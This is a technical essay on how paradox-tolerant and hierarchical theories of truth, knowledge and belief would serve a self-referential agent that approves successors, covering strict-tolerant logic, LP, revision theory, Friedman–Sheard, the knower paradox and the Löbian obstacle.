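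Being unable to chain inferences is a serious loss for an agent with successors, because an agent normally stores what it has proved so that later states can use it as a premise. In strict-tolerant logic this is safe only for strictly true conclusions, so the agent needs to know which of its conclusions are true and not also false.

### Acting on a claim that is both

If the agent never presses the button, the "Kept" sentences again share a single status, which in LP can be only true, only false, or both. A dialetheist need not choose "both" and could sensibly say that the duty is not kept. But changing the gaps of the least fixed point to gluts makes all these sentences both true and false. Suppose the designer makes this change.

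Suppose also that in each state n the agent waits if "Kept(n+1)" is at least true, and otherwise presses. It then waits in every state. Since it never presses, the "Kept" sentences can indeed all be both true and false, and no fact ever makes the agent stop waiting.

The agent should wait only if "Kept(n+1)" is true and not false, but the wording of this condition matters:

| The agent waits in state 0 if it can assert | Value when "Kept(1)" is both | Result |
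|---|---|---|
| "Kept(1)" | both | it waits |
| "'Kept(1)' is true, and 'not Kept(1)' is not true" | both | it waits |
| J(Kept(1)) | false | it presses |

The second condition is the natural way to write "true and not false" in LP, but it doesn't change what the agent does. The third works, but it uses the operator that brings back the paradox.

The same problem arose in an online discussion of *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft*, a proposal to use LP for agents that approve successors of their own design. The proposed agent takes an action if it can prove that the action leads to its goal. A commenter pointed out that the agent might also be able to prove the opposite, and suggested also requiring that the action does not lead to the goal failing. The commenter suspected that "consistently" would be hard to express, but the draft's author thought the requirement might work,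 because "only true" is one of LP's values. But if the agent takes the action and "the goal is achieved" is both true and false, then the requirement is also both, and the agent can still assert it.

A better test is Priest's "if A, then everything is true". The designer can add an axiom that everything follows if a claim about pressing the button is both true and false. Suppose the agent is certain to press in state 1. Then "not Kept(1)" implies that it does not press in state 1, which contradicts the plan, so by the axiom everything follows. The agent can prove "if not Kept(1), then everything is true", and it may safely wait. If no press is coming and "Kept(1)" is both true and false, the agent cannot prove this conditional unless it can already prove everything. The test requires a conditional that supports modus ponens, with the restrictions that Curry's paradox imposes.

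A simpler test checks the agent's records. The agent waits only if it has proved "Kept(1)" and has not proved "not Kept(1)" by a deadline. Like refusal by default, this test avoids revenge, but the agent may still prove "not Kept(1)" later.

When an agent judges its own safety, a stricter test can make it reject a harmless plan. If every state is harmless, the "Acceptable" sentences can all be both true and false, just like the "Kept" sentences of an agent that never presses. An agent that acts on any claim that is at least true approves both the harmless plan and the endless postponement. An agent that requires claims to be true and not false refuses both, as a gap theorist's agent would.

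The dialetheist has no such choice of value for the commitment that this very commitment will not be kept, which has to be both true and false. If the agent must send one report when it has kept the commitment and another when it has not, it has grounds for sending both. Priest discusses a similar case, in which a speaker is both right and wrong, so that one ought both to assert and to reject the same claim. He accepts that such dilemmas can occur. If the agent can send only one report, its designer has to supply a further rule for choosing between them.

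## Do levels of truth or changing verdicts do better?

An agent that accepts gaps or gluts has to give up part of classical logic. It can keep all of classical logic if it gives up a single, fixed truth predicate that applies to every sentence of its own language. Tarski used many truth predicates, each applying only to sentences on lower levels.

### An agent with levels of truth

The predicate True₀ covers only sentences without a truth predicate. True₁ also covers sentences containing True₀, True₂ also covers sentences containing True₁, and so on. Each predicate obeys the T-scheme for the sentences it covers and is false of everything else. The diagonal lemma still provides a liar sentence, "this sentence is not true₀", but True₀ does not cover it. The sentence is therefore not true₀, which makes it true₁ without contradiction.

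Levels let an agent prove that a weaker system is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes a theory, often called CT, that adds a truth predicate, True₀, to Peano arithmetic. Its axioms include "'not A' is true₀ if and only if A is not true₀" for every arithmetical sentence A, with similar axioms for "and", "or" and the quantifiers. CT also allows induction for formulas containing True₀. It proves that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true₀ and that the rules of inference preserve truth₀. It then proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true₀.

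Without the extra induction, the theory proves no arithmetic beyond Peano arithmetic. Cezary Cieśliński, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło found in 2024 that adding a harmless-looking axiom instead, that every true₀ disjunction, however long, has a true₀ disjunct, also lets the theory prove more than Peano arithmetic.

An agent that uses CT can therefore vouch for a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. It cannot use True₀ to vouch for a successor that uses CT, because some of that successor's conclusions will contain True₀.

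The running example has the same limit. If the "true" in the definition of "Acceptable(n)" means true₀, then "Acceptable(n+1)" contains True₀, which does not cover it, so every state is unacceptable, however harmless. The designer has to write a separate standard for each state:

| State | What its standard requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | State 0 is harmless, and "state 1 meets its standard" is true₂. |
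| 1 | State 1 is harmless, and "state 2 meets its standard" is true₁. |
| 2 | State 2 is harmless, and "state 3 meets its standard" is true₀. |
| 3 | State 3 is harmless. |

State 3 can hand over to anything at all, because its standard does not mention a successor. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Even if state 0 uses a predicate True_ω that covers all the finite levels, the standard of state 1 must use some particular finite level, which limits how many states can follow. (Hierarchies without a bottom level avoid a last state but have their own trouble with endless futures.)

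Kripke objected that speakers often cannot know which level they need. In his example, Dean and Nixon each say that everything the other has said about Watergate is false. Dean needs a level above every level Nixon has used, but he may not know what Nixon has said. Nixon also needs a level above Dean's, so no choice of levels works for both.

A designer can require an index on every "true", so the lack of indices in English does not matter for an agent, but Kripke's objection still applies. Suppose the agent asserts "everything my successor concludes is true₅", and the successor later reaches a correct conclusion that contains "true₅". The agent's endorsement is then false, although the successor made no mistake. Also, two states that audit each other's records cannot both have the higher level.

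### The same words in two places

Kripke wanted sentences to find their own levels. In *Pointers to Truth*, Gaifman (1992) pursues this idea by giving truth values to particular occurrences of a sentence. Suppose someone writes "the sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1. Anyone who tries to evaluate it goes in a circle, so it is apparently not true. If they write this conclusion on line 2, it repeats line 1 word for word.

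Gaifman's procedure evaluates the two lines as follows.

1. Line 1 depends only on itself, and no ordinary rule gives it a truth value. The procedure assigns the value GAP to closed loops of this kind.
2. Line 2 depends on line 1 but is not part of the loop. Because line 1 has the value GAP, the claim "the sentence on line 1 is true" is false when it occurs within line 2.
3. Line 2 is the negation of that claim, so line 2 is true.

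The second step uses what Gaifman calls a jump rule. In Kripke's theory, which lacks this rule, neither line has a truth value. An occurrence's level is roughly the number of nested jumps its evaluation takes, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The method is not fully classical, since some occurrences get the value GAP. A sentence can have a truth value in one occurrence and GAP in another, but it is never true in one and false in another.

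Contextualists also hold that line 2 can succeed where line 1 fails, but Gaifman argues that "true" has the same meaning on both lines. If it meant truth at a higher level on line 2, line 2 would be false, because the sentence on line 1 is true at that level.

This method would let an agent report an earlier failure. Suppose state 0 records "the verdict of state 0 is not true", and state 1 reviews the record and repeats the sentence. State 0's verdict fails, and state 1's is true. The agent therefore has to store each conclusion with the state that reached it. If it merged duplicate sentences to save memory, it could no longer tell the failed verdict from the true one.

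The method also works when a duty is circular. Suppose two parts of an agent each record "I press the button, or the other part's verdict is true", and neither presses. Each verdict then depends only on the other, so both get the value GAP, and a third part can truly record that neither is true. If either part presses, both verdicts are true.

The verdicts in an endless postponement do not form a closed loop, because none of them leads back to an earlier one. When no other rule applies, Gaifman's basic procedure assigns GAP to everything that remains. This includes any later report that "Kept(0)" is not true, because the report's value depends on the value of "Kept(0)". Gaifman proved that this step is never needed if each occurrence depends, directly or indirectly, on only finitely many others. More elaborate versions handle some infinite cases, but Gaifman expects that a sufficiently expressive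 language will always have some failures that nobody can report.

### Truth as a circular definition

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently proposed the revision theory of truth in 1982, and Gupta developed it further with Nuel Belnap. The theory gives every sentence a classical truth value at each stage but lets the value change between stages. Bolander writes out the definition of truth behind it, in which "x is true" means that x is "A₁" and A₁, or x is "A₂" and A₂, and so on through all the sentences of the language. Some of these sentences contain "true", so the definition is circular.

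Gupta and Belnap use the definition as a rule for revising guesses. One starts with any guess about which sentences are true and evaluates every sentence classically on that assumption. The sentences that come out true form the next guess. Unlike Kripke's procedure, this can remove sentences as well as add them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* works through the liar and the truth-teller, and also three sentences that refer to one another. The table gives those three to states of an agent:

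| Sentence | Stage 0 (guess) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liar | not true | true | not true | true | not true |
| The truth-teller, first guess | true | true | true | true | true |
| The truth-teller, second guess | not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |
| State 0: "the verdict of state 1 or of state 2 is true" | not true | true | true | true | true |
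| State 1: "the verdict of state 0 is true" | true | not true | true | true | true |
| State 2: "the verdict of state 0 is not true" | not true | true | not true | not true | not true |

A sentence is stably true in a sequence of revisions if it is true at every stage from some point on. It is categorically true if it is stably true whatever the initial guess. The liar never becomes stable, and the truth-teller's stable value depends on the initial guess. The verdicts of states 0 and 1 are categorically true, and the verdict of state 2 is categorically false. In Kripke's least fixed point, none of these three verdicts has a truth value, so the revision theory does better here.

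The revisions continue past the finite stages. At a limit stage such as ω, a sentence that has settled keeps its value. Gupta and Belnap allow either value for a sentence that has not settled, whereas Herzberger makes it untrue.

If state 3 is harmful, "Acceptable(0)" is untrue from stage 4 onwards, whatever the initial guess. But if every state is harmless, each revision gives "Acceptable(n)" the value that "Acceptable(n+1)" had before. If these sentences all start with the same value, they keep it. If their starting values alternate between true and untrue from one sentence to the next, each sentence switches value at every finite stage, although none of them contains "not". Even "if Acceptable(1), then Acceptable(0)" is untrue at every other stage in that case.

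The "Kept" sentences behave the same way if the agent never presses the button. Classical logic holds at every stage, but the theory still yields no verdict for the agent on endless harmlessness or endless postponement.

### Friedman and Sheard's theory

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a set of axioms in 1987, now called FS, that fits the finite stages of revision. Because of the liar, a classical theory of truth cannot contain both of the following principles for every sentence A:

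- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- "'A is true' is true" if and only if A is true.

KF keeps the second principle, while FS keeps the first and the matching principles for "and", "or" and the quantifiers. FS allows capture and release only as rules for theorems, so if it proves A, it also proves "A is true", and vice versa. The liar derivation fails in FS because it applies release to a supposition.

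FS is consistent and proves neither L nor "not L". If it proved L, for example, it would also prove "L is true", which contradicts L. Therefore, unlike an agent that uses KF, an agent that uses FS never proves a sentence that it also proves untrue. It also keeps the classical reasoning that PKF gives up.

But FS is omega-inconsistent. In 1985 Vann McGee proved that a theory with basic arithmetic is omega-inconsistent if it satisfies four conditions, which Halbach and Rossi list:

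- If the theory proves A, it proves "A is true".
- If "if A, then B" and A are both true, then B is true.
- If "not A" is true, then A is not true.
- If every instance of a general claim is true, then the general claim is true.

FS satisfies all four. McGee's proof uses a sequence of sentences that an agent might well produce. Let E₀, the verdict of state 0, be "some state's verdict is not true". In each later state, the agent certifies the previous verdict, so E₁ is "E₀ is true", E₂ is "E₁ is true", and so on.

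1. Suppose not E₀. Then every state's verdict is true, including E₀.
2. Each later verdict is also true, so "Eₙ is true" is true for every n. By the last condition, "every state's verdict is true" is true.
3. That sentence is equivalent to "not E₀", so "not E₀" is true and E₀ is not. This contradicts step 1. The theory therefore proves E₀.
4. By the first condition, the theory proves "E₀ is true". This is E₁, so it also proves "E₁ is true", and so on for every state.

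For each state, the agent can therefore prove that the state's verdict is true, but it can also prove that some state's verdict is not true. Suppose it considers a plan to keep running until the first untrue verdict and then shut down. It can prove that this moment will come, so it might accept the plan as one that ends. But for any particular state, it can prove that the moment has not yet come.

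Predicates about time can cause similar trouble. Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb considered the predicates "will always be the case" and "has always been the case", together with ordinary-looking principles such as "if A is the case, then it will always be the case that A was once the case". Let W be equivalent to "it will always be the case that W was once false". If W is false now, then by this principle it will always be the case that W was once false. That makes W true, which contradicts the assumption, so W is provable.

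A further rule lets the agent infer that whatever it can prove has always been and will always be the case. It can then prove that, at every later time, W will have been true at all earlier times. But W implies that, at every later time, W will have been false at some earlier time. Both can hold only if there are no later times, so the agent has proved that it has no future. An agent can avoid this by numbering its states and using ordinary quantifiers, as in "for every n, state n is harmless", instead of a predicate for what will always be the case.

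### A truth predicate that develops

An omega-inconsistent theory cannot hold of the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It can hold only if there are "non-standard" numbers that come after all of these, and the state with the untrue verdict would then have a non-standard number. Gorbow (2025), in *Development Processes*, argues that one can accept FS without accepting such numbers if one regards truth as something that develops.

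Gorbow's model consists of the finite stages of revision. Arithmetic is standard at every stage, and only the extension of "true" changes. A sentence counts as satisfied if it holds at every stage from some point on. Every theorem of FS is satisfied, although they never all hold at the same stage. The liar sentence L holds at every other stage, so neither L nor "not L" is satisfied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a sequence like McGee's. If every sentence starts as untrue, the first three verdicts develop as follows:

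| Verdict | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 | ω+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | not true | true | true | true | ... | true | not true | true | true |
| E₁ | not true | not true | true | true | ... | true | true | not true | true |
| E₂ | not true | not true | not true | true | ... | true | true | true | not true |

Each verdict becomes true at some finite stage and stays true at all later finite stages. But at every finite stage some verdicts further along are still untrue, so the claim that some verdict is untrue always holds too. This explains how FS can prove both without extra numbers. Gorbow does not go beyond the finite stages, and doing so would not settle the matter. At stage ω all the verdicts are true, which makes E₀ untrue at the next stage. The failure then moves along the sequence again.

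The model removes the objection that FS needs non-standard numbers, but it does not solve the agent's planning problem. FS still proves that the shutdown will come, and in the model this means only that at each stage some later verdict has yet to become true. The agent cannot wait for the process to finish, because the stages, which Gorbow describes as steps in a conceptual process, are not moments in time. To use FS safely, the agent would have to read each theorem as "this holds from some stage on" and never combine infinitely many theorems, because there may be no stage from which all of them hold.

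The danger is limited to claims that involve truth. Any proof in FS uses the rules for capture and release only finitely often. A theorem that Gorbow takes from Volker Halbach shows that FS with a limit on the number of uses holds in standard arithmetic with a fixed extension for "true". Every theorem of FS that does not mention truth is therefore correct. If "state n is harmless" is an arithmetical claim about the agent's program, an agent using FS cannot prove it for each state and also prove that some state is harmful.

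A designer could therefore limit how often the agent may use the two rules, and the resulting theory would be omega-consistent. But the limit has to cover the agent and all its successors together. If each successor could inherit earlier conclusions and restart the count, the line of successors could together prove everything that FS proves. An endless line would eventually use up any finite limit, just as it runs out of levels in Tarski's hierarchy.

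## Can an agent apply partial predicates to its own knowledge and belief?

The words "know" and "believe", like "true", apply to sentences that contain them, and they have paradoxes of their own. An agent would therefore still face paradoxes if it dropped "true" to avoid these difficulties and judged its successors by what they know or believe. One such standard is "I will never believe a contradiction".

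Agents have good reasons to apply words like "know" and "believe" to themselves. In the MIRI interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (2014), Bolander explains that agents need these words to understand their role among other agents and to learn by noticing the shortcomings of their own knowledge. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to put a striped block on a dotted one, when the robot has no information about any striped block. To realize that it should ask where the block is, the robot must first conclude that it does not know.

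### Operators and predicates

Logicians can treat "know" as a modal operator, which attaches to a sentence A, as "not" does, to form the sentence "it is known that A". They can also treat it as a predicate, which applies to the code of a sentence, as "true" does. A predicate can also apply to a variable, so an agent can write "for every x, if I believe x tomorrow, then x is true". An ordinary operator cannot do this because it attaches only to whole sentences.

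Bolander describes an agent, Ole, that sends two others, Bill and Sue, to gather information. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site Sue visited and infers that Bill knows everything Sue knows, so Ole needs to question only Bill. An agent could use the same inference to decide whether it may delete an old state once a new one is running.

Early work on planning also treated knowledge in first-order logic. Konolige's *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System* (1980) and Morgenstern's *A First Order Theory of Planning, Knowledge, and Action* (1986) are two examples. Ernest Davis, who built on a project with Morgenstern, wanted agents to be able to tell each other what any agent knew, knows or will know.

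### The knower paradox

If knowledge is expressed as a predicate, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence β equivalent to "the agent does not know β". David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the resulting paradox in 1960.

1. Suppose the agent knows β. By release, β holds. But then the agent does not know β, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So the agent does not know β.
3. This is equivalent to β, so β holds.
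4. The agent can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, so it comes to know β. This contradicts step 2.

Step 4 does not rely on capture, which knowledge does not obey. It is enough that the agent knows what it has proved.

Montague turned the paradox into a theorem in 1963, and Richmond Thomason proved a similar one about belief in 1980. Bolander added a third. Each theorem shows that a list of plausible principles is inconsistent. In Bolander's formulation, the lists are as follows, with "believes" in place of "knows" for Thomason's theorem and Bolander's own:

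| Principle | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: if the agent knows A, then A. | yes | no | no |
| Self-trust: the agent knows "if I know A, then A". | yes | yes | no |
| Arithmetic: the agent knows every theorem of basic arithmetic, including logic. | yes | yes | yes |
| Closure: if the agent knows A and "if A, then B", it knows B. | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency: the agent never knows both A and "not A". | no | yes | yes |
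| Positive introspection: if the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A. | no | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection: if the agent does not know A, it knows that it does not. | no | no | yes |

In Thomason's theorem, the agent may have false beliefs, but it trusts its beliefs, so it can still derive the paradox. It comes to believe both β and "I do not believe β". By positive introspection it also believes "I believe β", so its beliefs are inconsistent.

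Bolander's theorem does not assume self-trust. If the agent believes β, then by closure it believes "I do not believe β", and by positive introspection it believes "I believe β", which violates consistency. So it does not believe β. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe β, which is equivalent to β, so it believes β after all. An agent can therefore run into the paradox without claiming that its beliefs are true, just by having complete insight into what it believes.

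Provability in Peano arithmetic obeys arithmetic, closure and positive introspection. These theorems do not apply to it because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is consistent (Gödel's theorem) or that whatever it proves is so (Löb's theorem).

The knower paradox may be just a version of the liar paradox, since knowledge implies truth. A commenter on Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), showed how much of the paradox this explains by replacing "the agent knows x" with "x is true and the sky is blue". Steps 1 to 3 still work, so the new version of β holds, and by capture it is true. But it is equivalent to "it is not the case that this sentence is true and the sky is blue", so it follows that the sky is not blue. This absurd result does not depend on any assumption about knowledge. The objection does not affect the theorems about belief, because belief does not imply truth.

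### Letting time pass

Bolander notes that although Mr X cannot know the sentence "Mr X does not know this sentence", Mr Y can know it without contradiction. The same applies to an agent's successive states. Let β be "state 0 does not know this sentence". If the agent does not complete the argument for β until state 1, then state 1 can know β. Closure fails, because state 0 does not yet know everything that follows from what it knows. But the paradox returns with "no state of this agent ever knows this sentence", whichever state completes the argument.

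Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, also blames part of the trouble on treating all of an agent's beliefs as held at once. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs. If it notices this and forms the belief "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. "I have at least two beliefs" would have stayed true. Perlis calls a theory of belief dynamic if its general principles still hold when the agent gains new particular beliefs, and static if they may not. An agent that adopts a standard for its own beliefs should check that adopting the standard does not violate it.

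### Keeping to safe sentences

Montague's theorem persuaded many researchers to go back to operators. Perlis replied that operators are safe only if the language cannot describe how to substitute one expression for another. Adding an operator that asserts the result of such a substitution makes modal logics inconsistent in the same way. Perlis thinks a reasoner needs to talk about substitution. If someone asks an agent why it said "Mr. Smith" instead of "John", it has to be able to consider the sentence it did not say.

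In the 1980s Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept the predicate but restricted the principles to "regular" sentences, in which "know" applies to particular quoted sentences and never to a variable. This makes both Montague's list and Thomason's consistent. Bolander objects that the restriction excludes every general claim about knowledge, and since expressing such claims was the reason for choosing a predicate, the agent might as well use an operator. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result to some general claims in 1998. Bolander points out that their axioms allow the special quantifiers in those claims to range over nothing, so their theorem adds almost nothing to the earlier one.

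A designer who wants to exclude fewer sentences has to find the dangerous ones, and they can look harmless. In Bolander's example, the robot records what it has noticed about the striped block:

φ: for every x, if x is about the striped block, then I do not know x.

Let φ be the sentence saying that the robot knows nothing about the block, and suppose a sentence is "about" the block if it contains the block's name. Then φ is itself about the block. If the robot knows φ, then φ is true by release (whatever is known is true), so the robot does not know φ. The robot's admission of ignorance therefore leads to a contradiction. Bolander notes that a different definition of "about" avoids this.

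To find such sentences, Bolander draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. A sentence is self-referential if some path of arrows leads from it back to itself. Bolander uses these graphs to find larger sets of sentences for which the principles are consistent. The agent keeps classical logic, but it can apply release or self-trust only to sentences in the chosen set, which limits what it can say about its successors. For example, "Everything I believe tomorrow is true" refers to itself if the agent still believes it tomorrow.

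### Partial predicates for knowledge and belief

Perlis's first paper on the subject, *Languages with Self Reference I* (1985), used partiality instead of excluding sentences. Perlis argues that a proper treatment of beliefs depends on self-reference, and proposes a theory of quotation and unquotation without a hierarchy of languages. The theory replaces every "'B' is not true" on the right-hand side of the T-scheme with "'not B' is true". For the liar sentence L, this yields only "L is true if and only if 'not L' is true". If no sentence is true together with its negation, then neither L nor "not L" is true. As in KF, the truth predicate is partial and the logic is classical, and the theory has the same oddity of proving both L and "L is not true", but it lets the agent express "some of my beliefs are not true" in its own language.

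Knowledge can also be a partial predicate. Horsten (1998), in *A Kripkean Approach to Unknowability and Truth*, recalls that Kripke briefly considered extending his method to notions such as necessity. Horsten uses partial predicates for truth and for what a subject can know, and builds up their extensions and anti-extensions in stages.

If "the agent knows β" has no truth value, the derivation of the knower paradox stops at step 2, where the proof by contradiction fails as it does in the liar paradox.

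The anti-extension of "known" needs its own rules, because a sentence can be unknown without being false. β can therefore also be treated as true but unknown. If some rule puts β in the anti-extension of "known", then "the agent does not know β" is true, and so is β. This is consistent, but the same treatment would make the liar both true and not true. The rule must not count a sentence as unknown just because the agent has not yet come to know it, since the construction would then no longer be monotone.

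Some philosophical accounts of knowledge can by themselves force a verdict to be withdrawn at a later stage. Many philosophers hold that knowledge requires safe belief, where a belief in A is safe if A is true in all the most similar situations in which the agent believes A. Suppose A is untrue in a very similar situation, and it is not yet settled whether the agent believes A there. For now, the belief counts as safe. If a later stage settles that the agent does believe A there, the verdict that the belief is safe has to be withdrawn.

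Stern (2021), in *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge*, credits this observation to 2019 work by Banick. Stern still tried to construct fixed points in revision-like stages, but withdrew the paper because a definition the construction needs does not work. Ordinary belief is easier to handle, because if an agent believes A when A is true in every situation it considers possible, the step stays monotone and has fixed points.

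### Conclusions from what one does not believe

An agent often has to act on the absence of a belief, as in "if I had a meeting today, I would know about it". In the 1980s, the computer scientist Robert Moore called such statements autoepistemic and designed a logic for them. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) describe them as statements about the reasoner's own beliefs, or about a theory's own theorems.

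Suppose an agent's whole theory consists of three rules:

- If I do not believe that the log is damaged, then state 1 is harmless.
- If I believe that state 2 is harmless, then state 2 is harmless.
- If I do not believe that state 3 is harmless, then state 3 is harmless.

Kripke's method defines the agent's beliefs using the Kripke–Kleene least fixed point. The agent keeps two collections of possible situations. The wide collection contains every situation that the rules have not yet excluded. The narrow one contains the situations in which all the rules hold, however the open questions about the agent's beliefs turn out. The agent believes A if A holds throughout the wide collection, and does not believe A if A fails somewhere in the narrow one. Otherwise, whether it believes A stays open.

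At the start, the wide collection contains all situations and the narrow one contains none, so every question about these four claims is open. The narrow collection then gains the situations in which states 1, 2 and 3 are all harmless, because the rules hold there whatever the agent believes. The log is undamaged in some of these situations, so the agent does not believe that the log is damaged. The rule about the log then excludes every situation in which state 1 is harmful, so the agent believes that state 1 is harmless, and nothing changes after that.

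| Does the agent believe that ... | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| the log is damaged? | open | no | no |
| state 1 is harmless? | open | open | yes |
| state 2 is harmless? | open | open | open |
| state 3 is harmless? | open | open | open |

The rule about state 2 is like the truth-teller, since either answer is consistent with it. The rule about state 3 is like the liar. If the agent does not believe that state 3 is harmless, the rule implies that it is harmless, so the agent should believe it. If the agent does believe it, the rule no longer applies and nothing supports the belief.

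In Moore's own logic, every question of this kind must have a yes or no answer. Because of the rule about state 3, no set of beliefs then fits the theory, and the agent loses its conclusion about state 1 as well. If the logic allows truth-value gaps, the bad rule doesn't affect the rest of the theory, and the agent keeps its conclusion about state 1. An agent that hands over only to a state it believes to be harmless will then choose state 1 and refuse the other two.

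The agent should still be careful about adopting rules like the one about the log. Denecker and colleagues distinguish "most birds fly" from "if a bird might fly for all I know, it flies". The first can be true when there are exceptions, but a single exception that the agent has not heard of makes the second false. Similarly, it may be true that most successors with no reported damage are harmless. The agent's rule is much stronger, because it implies that the agent would know about any damage that mattered.

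### Can it be unsettled whether an agent believes something?

The open questions in this example are about the agent's own mind. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, argues that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also accept that claims about what an agent believes can lack a truth value. Some very plausible principles of rational belief are inconsistent in classical logic but become consistent if such gaps are allowed. Caie holds that, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of an agent's mind that makes the agent most rational. A commitment to classical logic would be a reason to reject that description, but a gap theorist has already given up that commitment.

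Field advises rejecting both the liar sentence L and "not L". Caie argues that advice of this kind brings back the paradoxes of belief, and that a rational agent's attitude should instead mirror the sentence, so that if L has no truth value, neither does "the agent believes L".

The argument is less convincing for an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences, because checking the store gives a definite answer about whether a sentence is there. Caie accepts that gaps may not fit theories on which each belief is a separate state with its own content. Gaps fit better if an agent's beliefs are a single picture of how the world might be, from which we read off particular beliefs. For an agent with a store, giving up closure is more natural. If β is the sentence "β is not in my store" and the agent never stores it, then β is true but not stored.

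### Believing that one's beliefs are consistent

Any agent would want its beliefs to be consistent, but it may be unable to believe that they are. Schwarz considers the set of mathematical sentences that an agent believes, together with everything that Peano arithmetic can derive from them. Suppose this larger set is consistent and a program could list the agent's beliefs. Then, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the set cannot contain the sentence "0 = 1 does not follow from my beliefs", so the agent cannot consistently believe it.

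Schwarz then argues that the agent need not be a program, as long as it is aware of its beliefs in the sense of positive introspection. The proof adds this condition to arithmetic as an axiom. Schwarz takes the result to suggest that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, as our concept of truth is.

A commenter found a gap in the argument, and Schwarz conceded it in April 2026. An agent could have "0 = 0" as its only mathematical belief and also believe that its mathematical beliefs are consistent. The second belief is about the agent, not mathematics, so it need not be in the set to which the theorem applies.

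An agent cannot use that escape if it keeps all its beliefs as sentences of one formal language and describes them by the program that lists them, because the listed set then contains everything it believes. A partial predicate would not help either. For such an agent, "0 = 1 does not follow from my beliefs" is an ordinary claim of arithmetic, so it has a truth value however "believe" is treated.

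## Does a partial truth predicate let an agent trust its later self?

An agent that cannot consistently believe in its own consistency also has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares show how it arises in a simple design for an agent that can rewrite itself.

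### An agent that acts on proofs

The suggester-verifier agent starts with a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for better actions. It is intelligent, but the designer does not fully trust it, so it must supply a proof with each action it suggests. The proof must show, in a formal system T, that the action's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. As long as T proves only truths, the agent can expect to do at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

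In this model, an agent can rewrite itself, and doing so is an action like any other. Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design that has a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a system T′ for its proofs. The argument for the rewrite is as follows.

1. If the successor always followed its new fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as today's default action. (This is an assumption about the environment.)
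2. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved in T′ to be at least as good. (The agent can see this from the successor's code.)
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is. (This is the soundness scheme for T′.)
4. So the successor's actions will always be at least as good as its defaults. (From 2 and 3.)
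5. So the rewrite is at least as good as today's default action. (From 1 and 4.)

The agent has to carry out this argument in T, and step 3 is the obstacle. An agent that keeps its design would normally keep its proof system too, so T′ would be T. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "if this action is provably at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good" only if T already proves that the action is at least as good. Step 3 covers every possible action, so T would have to prove that no action is worse than the default, which would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy.

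A designer could use the diagonal lemma to write down a system that includes its own soundness scheme among its axioms, but that system would be inconsistent and would also let the agent justify putting off a duty forever. With an ordinary consistent system, the agent cannot use this argument even for an exact copy of itself.

A further problem is that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback of carrying on as it is. If its proof system were inconsistent, the existing program might find a "proof" in favour of any action, including the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its proof system is consistent.

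### Four kinds of trust

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent seems entitled to act but cannot justify doing so. Suppose the agent reasons in a system S and may hand over to state 1 only after proving A, the statement "state 1 is harmless".

| Kind of trust | What the agent knows | What it cannot infer |
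|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant that also reasons in S has proved A. | A |
| Reflective | S has a proof of A, but the proof is too long for any computer to write out. | A |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, S proves "state n is harmless". | Every state is harmless. |
| Disjunctive | Either A holds or S proves A. | A |

With naturalistic trust, the agent can fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be. It cannot do this with reflective trust.

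The designer can solve both problems by changing the rule for action so that the agent may hand over if it has proved either A or "A is provable in S". This does not help with disjunctive trust, because there the agent has proved that one of them holds but has not proved either one.

A partial truth predicate also does not help with reflectively coherent trust, where the agent has a proof for each state but no single proof that covers them all. No consistent system S with enough arithmetic can always step from "each instance is provable" to the general claim. For example, S can prove that, for every number g, it proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If g does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if g does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. The step to the general claim would therefore give S a proof of its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot have.

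If the agent deletes "it is provable that" wherever it occurs, it can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1", which is a version of Gödel's second theorem. The deletion turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's own solution uses a predicate for what one may assert.

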